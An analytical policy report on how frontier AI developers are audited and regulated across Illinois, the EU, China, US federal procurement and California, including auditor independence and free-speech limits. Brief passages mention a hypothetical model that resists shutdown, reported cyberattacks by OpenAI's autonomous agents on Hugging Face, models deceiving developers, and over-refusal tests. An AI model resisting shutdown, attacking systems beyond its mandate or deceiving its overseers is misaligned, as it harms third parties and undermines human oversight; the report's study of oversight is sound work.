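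The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to reassess their safety frameworks periodically, and sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they have stopped following it, for instance after a serious incident. This goes further than the Illinois audit because it examines whether the framework is adequate. Again, the company makes the assessment itself, though the Code also provides for outside evaluators to test models in some circumstances.

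### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of checks. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the problems get fixed.

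The outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what they are intended to do. The Accord names a few dangers that controls should address, including cyberattacks and chemical threats, but the auditor would have no grounds to fault a company that had never tried to detect, say, manipulation of its users.

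The commentary also notes that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no duty to publish their findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it specifies no single testing method. A company that ignored the Accord would face no legal penalty. The signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify" the steps over time, but in December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described the Accord as voluntary.

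In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups and presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, describes the terms. Apollo Research, one of the groups, planned to have six people work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team would examine claims such as that training had not rewarded models for working against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

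Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, considers this access too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. The Slack messages matter because staff may discuss a problem months before anyone writes a formal document about it. An Illinois auditor would have a stronger claim to see them if they were "reasonably necessary" for judging compliance.

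### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed any law requiring such audits. The most detailed proposal is the House's *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. Illinois has a similar requirement.

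An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would conduct a more thorough review of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years. It would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, the reviewer would send its result to the developer and the department at the same time, every six months. This would make it harder for a company to have a bad result softened before officials saw it.

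Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Applying this test comes close to a value audit, because somebody has to decide how to weigh the two. Suppose a model would speed up cancer research but carries a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.1 lives a year, so a reviewer who compared only expected deaths would approve the model if the research saved even one life a year. Many people would give a catastrophe more weight than the same number of scattered deaths, and others would object if the people at risk weren't the ones who benefited. The definition doesn't settle which view a reviewer should take, and it doesn't mention public opinion.

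The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but AP notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

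A federal law could end the Illinois audit requirement before any audits begin. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, whereas Trahan's version would override only less stringent ones. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws and give the government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review each developer and its models, and it would override some state laws on outside evaluation.

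The table compares the main schemes. The penalty for the FRONTIER Act comes from a summary by Lori Trahan's office (2026).

| Scheme | What the review examines | How often | Access | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with Section 10, including the company's own framework | Yearly | Everything reasonably necessary, possibly only on site | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Civil penalties for skipping the audit or breaking the framework |
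| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Compliance with the framework and, for the largest developers, its adequacy | Yearly for compliance, every six months for adequacy | Full operations and company records, for adequacy reviews | Adequacy results go to the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and reporting rules |
| White House Accord | Whether controls operate as intended | Not specified | Not specified | Not required | None in law |
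| EU Code of Practice | Whether the framework is adequate and the company follows it | Periodically, and sooner after some events | Company reviews itself, with some outside testing | Mainly to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but signing helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The system's performance and continued compliance | Continuously | Provider uses its own data and data from deployers | No public report | Provider must correct a system that no longer complies |

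### Yearly audits and audits triggered by events

A developer can release and replace a model between two yearly audits. If a developer replaces its main model every four months and the auditor tests only the model on the market on the day of the audit, yearly audits would cover one model in three, and half-yearly audits would cover two in three. If a model stayed in use, a fault that appeared at a random moment would be present for an average of six months before the next yearly audit, or three months before the next half-yearly one.

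A yearly audit can still use records to check whether the company assessed the risks before each release, as its framework promised. The auditor can read the assessments in one visit and compare their dates with the release dates. A model's behaviour is harder to check afterwards. If a model withdrawn in May sometimes resisted being shut down, the auditor could discover this only from a log or by running a stored copy, and Illinois doesn't require the company to keep either. Yearly audits are therefore better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models' behaviour, which supports the proposal by Brundage and colleagues to add reviews after new releases and serious incidents.

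Illinois already requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it does not require an audit after either event.

If laws required reviews after certain events, their effect would depend largely on who defined those events. In Illinois, a company's own framework describes how it decides that a modification is substantial, so a company could avoid a review by releasing six small updates instead of one large one. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set the criteria.

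The definition of an incident matters as much. Under the Illinois Act, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement in either case. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which shook the field, according to Boise State Public Radio. A similar attack that injured nobody might not count as an incident in Illinois unless it met another of the Act's tests, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

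Audits triggered by events also have problems. An audit before release puts the auditor under pressure to finish quickly, because each day of delay costs the client money, while an audit after release leaves the public exposed until it is finished. A slow decline may not trigger an audit. For example, a safety team could shrink from forty people to fifteen over a year without any single resignation looking like an incident.

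The best arrangement is probably a yearly audit of the organisation, a short review of changes at each major release, and an investigation after any incident that meets the regulator's definition. In a year without incidents, the developer with three releases a year would have one audit and three short reviews, which a company with over $500 million in revenue could presumably afford.

That schedule could still miss a change in public values. A value audit would need other triggers, such as a surge in complaints about one rule or new evidence that the rule causes harm.

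## Laws that say which values an AI system must follow

A value audit needs a baseline, which a law can supply. China's government lists the content that chatbots must avoid and describes how to test for it. The US government sets principles for the language models it buys, and the EU requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. An auditor can work from any of these without first finding out what the public values, but the law's values may differ from the public's.

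### China's question banks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Article 17 requires a security assessment of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, set the standard for that assessment. It became the basis of a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

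The standard turns values into a list of 31 risks. Eight concern socialist core values and include inciting people to subvert state power and harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by gender, age or health. Twelve cover commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets, and violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two apply to sensitive services, including medical ones. One is content that has no gross errors but "cannot help the user", so a Chinese version of the dose chatbot might be scored lower for refusals its managers wanted.

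Under the standard's reference method, testers draw on banks of questions and a library of keywords:

| Material | Minimum size | Updated at least | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | Monthly | 1,000 | 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the system should refuse | 500 | Monthly | 300 | 95% refused |
| Questions the system should answer | 500 | Monthly | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
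| Keywords for spotting prohibited content | 10,000 | Weekly | None set | None set |

Testers run the first test twice, once with human reviewers and once with software such as keyword filters. A system could give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass, but the questions target the risks, so it should fail less often in ordinary use.

To pass both refusal tests, a chatbot's refusal rate must be at least 90 percentage points higher on the bank of forbidden questions than on the bank of permitted ones, so it can't pass by refusing everything or by answering everything. The permitted questions make this harder because they cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, all subjects that a cautious developer would be tempted to block entirely. For instance, a chatbot might have to refuse to write a slogan urging a province to secede,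 but answer a question about which ethnic groups live there.

A chatbot can meet the overall percentages while failing completely on one subject. A bank of 500 forbidden questions may contain only 20 on a particular risk, so a random sample of 300 would include about 12 of them, or 4% of the sample. A chatbot could answer all 12 and still pass if it refused nearly all the others. It could likewise refuse every permitted question about health and still pass. A chatbot can also pass by luck. If the bank is much larger than the sample, a chatbot that refuses 93% of the forbidden questions would still reach 95% in about one sample in ten. A provider that kept drawing new samples would more likely than not pass within seven attempts.

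It is also unclear how binding the refusal tests are. The 90% pass mark is in the standard's main text, but the refusal percentages appear only in an appendix "for reference". The main text requires only that services refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. The standard is nominally voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates, although it supports the registration process for AI services. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow such standards while they rush to develop new models.

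Still, the standard provides for tests of what a system does and publishes the pass marks, so a second assessor could check the first one's work. The Illinois audit law provides for no such tests and publishes no pass marks.

These tests check a chatbot's responses against the state's list, not against what Chinese citizens think. The organisations that drafted the standard included DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A chatbot can get a perfect score even if citizens disagree with the state about which questions should be forbidden. Monthly updates are meant to keep up with "actual cybersecurity requirements", not public opinion.

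The standard requires providers to bring content closer to "mainstream perception", but assessors check only that the provider has technical measures for accuracy. Providers must also accept complaints from the public and have staff analyse them. These complaints could show that people resent a rule about medical advice, for example, but are less likely to show disagreement with a political restriction, because people have good reason not to put such objections in writing.

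### Principles for AI that the US government buys

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

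The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can disclose such judgements by sharing the model's specification, evaluations or system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation). It is unclear how much disclosure would excuse, such as whether a company could instruct its model to favour one side if it published the instruction, because the same principle requires models to be neutral.

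The two principles can also conflict. When the evidence supports one party's claim, a truthful answer will sound partisan to the other party. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts, but researchers publish empirical studies of both. A model's summary of those studies could count as truth-seeking or as promoting a dogma, depending on who judged it.

Agencies check compliance mainly by reading documents. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires them to ask every vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance doesn't apply to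 national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, details of content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB's example of such a test is "prompt pairs" on political topics. A tester might ask a model for the best case for stricter gun laws, then for the best case for looser ones, and compare the length, tone and number of refusals. This is a good way to find a double standard, but it doesn't test accuracy, so a model that invented statistics for both sides could still appear balanced.

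In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Merve Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to amend only "to the extent practicable". User reports might reveal some of what vendors miss, but somebody would have to collect them and test the opposite version of each reported prompt, because an employee who gets a slanted answer usually can't tell whether the model slants the other way for a colleague.

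The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies use, had trouble turning the principles into a contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares its first two drafts. The March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" compliance, while the June draft required them to "ensure" it. The June draft also dropped DEI as the named example. GSA could test models without notice and didn't have to reveal its benchmarks unless it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor.

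Secret questions stop a vendor from training its model to pass the test. But if the vendor can't see the questions and the principle is vague, it can't know what the buyer considers neutral. A coalition that included the privacy group EPIC objected that the draft didn't explain how developers should implement or measure terms such as "objectivity". It also considered the requirement technically infeasible and open to political misuse.

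GSA relaxed much of this in the final clause, issued on 28 September 2026. Contractors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government can still run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use of a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If it ends a contract for cause, it can charge the contractor the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the affected order's value.

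Contractors must also, on request, supply documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but warns that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. She fears that officials could use the label to reject a vendor whose content they dislike.

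An unchanged model could have met the March standard, failed the June one and met the September one. Few theories of how values change would predict a shift and a reversal within seven months. An auditor who uses a government's stated principles as a baseline is therefore at least partly measuring how well a system matches current government policy.

The final clause does give agencies some evidence. When a model retrieves documents or completes a task in several steps, it must provide a summary of the steps it recorded, including through an audit trail (MeriTalk, *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). If an answer about immigration seemed slanted, an official might discover from the summary that the model had retrieved only one campaign group's report. The summary would help less if the slant came from training, because it doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

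Many value questions fall outside the two principles. If a federal hospital bought the dose chatbot, "truth-seeking" would forbid it from giving a parent a false figure, but not from refusing to give one. The principles wouldn't determine whether the hospital should protect patients from mistakes or trust them with the information.

### Fundamental rights in Article 27

The EU relies on rights that already have legal force. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination, among other rights. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect such rights before they first use it. This duty, like the logging duties, applies to Annex III systems from December 2027.

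The assessment is compulsory for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks. A city council would have to assess the hiring program before using it, but the supermarket chain would not, although an unfair rejection harms the applicant just as much.

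The deployer has to describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office is responsible for designing. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case or rely on one by the provider. If it has already assessed the system's effects on data protection under the GDPR, the new assessment adds to that one.

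Article 27 sets no fixed date for a review. The deployer decides whether any of the six listed elements has changed or gone out of date, and must update the assessment if so. If the council started using the hiring program to decide promotions, the affected groups would change and the council would have to update its assessment. But if residents came to believe that software should never rank people for jobs, none of the six elements would change, so the council could keep its old assessment.

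The Act's introductory text suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Deployers don't have to do this, but those people may be the best source for the third and fourth items on the list. A council's personnel department might not realise that the program marks down applicants who took years off to care for a relative, while a carers' charity would probably ask about that first.

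Rights have an advantage over opinion polls as a baseline because they protect minorities. Even if 80% of residents were happy with a program that rejected disabled applicants, the council would be violating those applicants' rights. But rights are broad and can conflict, as privacy and non-discrimination do over data about applicants' disabilities. Article 27 doesn't set a level of risk at which a deployer must abandon the system. An auditor could confirm that the council had identified the conflict, but would need another standard to judge whether it had balanced the two rights properly.

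### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law that requires testing an AI system's values may violate the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to control speech. The objection would be most serious if a law required every chatbot sold to the public to be ideologically neutral.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts for further analysis. But the majority said that a platform can be expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A developer that decides how its chatbot should discuss abortion seems to be making a similar choice.

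The comparison may not hold for all AI systems. The majority in *Moody* left open how the Constitution treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that handing decisions to an AI tool might weaken a platform's free-speech claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but this preliminary ruling does little to settle the question.

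The government has more freedom when it is buying something, which helps explain why Executive Order 14319 covers only procurement. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS, because the condition reached beyond the funded work. By the same reasoning, a federal contract could probably specify how the government's copy of a model behaves, but a requirement that the company change the version it sells to everyone else would be harder to defend.

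Laws that only require disclosure can also fail in court. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express views on contested political subjects. The court suggested that California might have required something narrower, such as a sample of removed posts without an explanation of the decisions. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce the reporting provisions.

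A few weeks before that ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had upheld a block on a requirement to assess whether online services could expose children to harmful content. That requirement was similar in form to an Article 27 assessment. Courts might therefore uphold an American version of Article 27 for hiring software, which makes decisions about people, but strike it down for chatbots, whose risks often come from what they tell people.

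Supporters of audits can reply that a government can check a lot without prescribing opinions. Discrimination law already applies to hiring, so an auditor can test whether a hiring program rejects disabled applicants, regardless of what its developer believes about equality. Safety tests can show whether a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have given states more room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial advertising. A count of how often a chatbot broke its developer's published rules seems closer to such a disclosure than to the reports in *X Corp.*, if the rules are clear enough for two auditors to reach the same count.

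This reply is fairly convincing for conformance audits, but less so for value audits, which judge the rules themselves. If a law made developers rewrite their specifications whenever a survey showed that the public disagreed, the state would again be overriding private choices about speech, this time to impose the majority's views instead of the legislature's. Requiring a developer to publish an auditor's criticism of its values could raise the same problem as *X Corp.* A value audit would be easier to defend legally if a public body carried it out, published the findings under its own name, and let the developer decide whether to change the rule. The public body would still need access to the developer's records, and the developer could ignore the findings.

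## Who could audit and who could enforce

Checking an AI developer involves four jobs: setting the standard, auditing the developer against it, supervising the auditor and punishing breaches. Under the Illinois audit law, a large developer writes much of its own standard and hires its own auditor. The law sets conditions for auditors but doesn't create a body to supervise them, and only the state's Attorney General can punish a breach.

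### Penalties in Illinois and powers in the EU

Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act, and can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. A user who thinks a company has broken its safety plan can complain to the Attorney General but can't sue under the Act. The law covers only companies with over $500 million in revenue, so a $3 million penalty would be less than 0.6% of any covered company's annual revenue. Bad publicity or several penalties at once may be a stronger deterrent.

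An attorney general can also act without an audit law. California doesn't require audits, but in November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But the state can bring such a lawsuit only after the damage is done, and it then has to find its own evidence.

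The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the health service's chatbot. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

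National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Article 21 lets them require a provider to hand over the logs it controls. Article 74 lets them examine the provider's documents and training data, and also its source code if other ways of checking the system have failed.

Article 77 gives powers to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission. If disabled applicants complain that the hiring program rejects them unfairly, the commission can obtain the documents that the Act requires the provider to keep. If these aren't enough to settle the complaint, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the program. This is probably the closest the Act comes to a value audit, because the commission can judge the program against a right and not only against the provider's own rules. But the commission has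 to choose to use these powers, because the Act doesn't require it to review any system on a schedule.

### Broken promises and the FTC

The United States has no federal regulator with comparable powers over AI developers, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy or do.

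A published safety plan can contain such statements. Suppose the chatbot's supplier promises that outsiders will test every new model for wrong medical advice, then releases one untested. The FTC could argue that customers chose the supplier partly because of the promise. The case would be harder if the promise concerned nerve agents, since the supplier could reply that hardly anyone picks a chatbot because of such a promise.

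The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

A more basic weakness is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The law might cover a false claim about values, such as an advertisement that patients had helped write the supplier's rules when none had. But a supplier that made no claim about patients' views could ignore them without deceiving anybody.

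### SB 813 and AB 1405

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. In September 2026, the state passed two more laws about private auditors, who could do some of this verification.

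The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) creates the "independent verification organisation", an auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe their proposed tests. Auditors may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, considering faults such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

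An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls these organisations "effectively super-auditors", able to assess whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. This leaves some room for a value audit, since an organisation could propose a way to test whether a rule against stating doses serves patients well. However, the public has no guaranteed role in choosing the standards. The agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the agency consults consumer groups and unions only "as appropriate".

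SB 813 expressly doesn't require any company to hire a verification organisation. Its first version gave developers a large incentive to hire one, because a developer whose AI system injured someone could have defended itself in court by showing that a private body had certified the system. Legislators weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed the presumption. Under the final text, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. This is fairer to injured people, since a certifier may have missed the fault, but it gives companies less reason to pay for an audit.

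The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) regulates a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. No state law requires a company's rules to match public values, so a value audit would usually fall outside this definition, and an unregistered firm could presumably conduct one.

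A registered auditor must not:

- have a financial or other interest that would impair its independence, apart from reasonable pay
- audit a system or process that it helped to design or run
- assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit
- let the people conducting the audit seek or accept a job with the company while it lasts

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped that restriction, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company can write a lenient report and apply right afterward.

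The law's rules on evidence are stronger. Auditors must keep their reports, and any documents needed to show the basis of their results, for at least ten years. Illinois makes the company keep the auditor's report but not the evidence behind it, so a later investigator could check an old finding more easily in California. The report must also describe any gaps in the auditor's access. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

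If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. The agency can also refer the auditor to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The public can report misconduct online, and auditors may not punish employees who do so.

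The register may be expensive for small auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a university group that audits two chatbots a year might give up. The agency could charge less and cover the rest with other state money.

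Other states are trying variations on the idea. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Connecticut has a pilot in which up to five such organisations can assess systems against state standards, and that Virginia is studying whether the model would work. It also cites a 2025 survey by Fathom in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of verification organisations. Fathom sponsored SB 813, so the survey result deserves some caution.

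### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November report

Governor Gavin Newsom shortened both timetables within weeks of signing the laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to open the register. The order doesn't bring forward the ban on unregistered auditors, so registration will apparently be optional for the first 13 months.

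The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, including whether large developers should have to host verification organisations on their premises and whether these organisations should verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a California state report published in November 2026, proposes that the state set baseline standards for AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters writes that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise, and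 that the report suggests considering whether the state should assign auditors to companies.

Under the plan Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would also have to prove that they comply. If they couldn't, a court could make proof a condition of developing further models. In most enforcement cases, the government has to prove the breach. Reversing that burden would help an auditor who suspects a gap in a company's monitoring but can't get the logs to prove it. Wiblin is campaigning for the plan and considers it much stronger than anything a government had previously proposed.

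The report is not law, and legislators could not introduce bills based on it until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. To start sooner, it would need a two-thirds majority in both houses or a special session called by the governor.

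Like the Illinois audit, the report covers only catastrophic risks, not everyday harms. According to CalMatters, the report's co-authors replied that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risks would make it easier to evaluate other harms later. Licences and access rules could plausibly carry over, but expertise is less likely to, because testing whether a model can design a pathogen does little to prepare auditors to find out what patients want.

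The table shows who would do each job under the main schemes.

| Scheme | Sets the standard | Audits | Supervises auditors | Punishes developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature, with most details left to the company | A firm the company hires | No dedicated body | Attorney General |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | EU law, with detail from standards organisations | Usually the provider itself, or an approved outside body for some systems | National authorities, for the outside bodies | National market surveillance authorities |
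| EU rules on general-purpose models | EU law and a voluntary code | The company, some outside evaluators, and the Commission if it chooses | No dedicated body | Commission |
| US consumer law | The company, through its public promises | Nobody on a schedule | Not applicable | FTC |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency identifies standards for auditors | A firm the company may choose to hire | Government Operations Agency | Neither law penalises developers |
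| California's November 2026 proposal | State | Licensed organisations, which the state might assign | State | State and courts |

### Auditors hired by the company

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that criticises it too harshly. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI laboratories so that the laboratories would keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

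Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, has heard similar worries from evaluators who want companies to let them back in, and she asks what they avoid saying as a result (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Neither Bauer-Kahan nor Saurous describes a specific finding that an evaluator softened, so their remarks are good evidence that the pressure exists but don't show how often evaluators give in to it.

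Defenders of this arrangement can argue that an auditor returning every year learns how the company's systems work and can spot changes that a newcomer would miss. The auditor also has a reputation to protect, because investors and customers would put little trust in a clean report from a firm known for leniency. But concern for reputation didn't prevent the failures in bond ratings, and AI auditing is too new for buyers to know which firms are lenient.

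Even an honest report may have no effect if nobody has the job of following it up. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, it found no public response from the company that was specific, proportionate and attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these faults without announcing it, so the study probably overstates how many they ignored. It found only one case in which a government responded with binding action.

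A legal duty to respond would help, but it could make audits shallower. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. His point applies to any compulsory audit, especially where the company can seek an auditor who also wants to do the minimum.

### Auditors assigned by the state

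If the state assigned auditors, a developer couldn't drop a strict one. Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay into a shared fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Some experimental support comes from Gujarat, India, where auditors of factory pollution reported more truthfully when a trial changed how they were chosen and paid.

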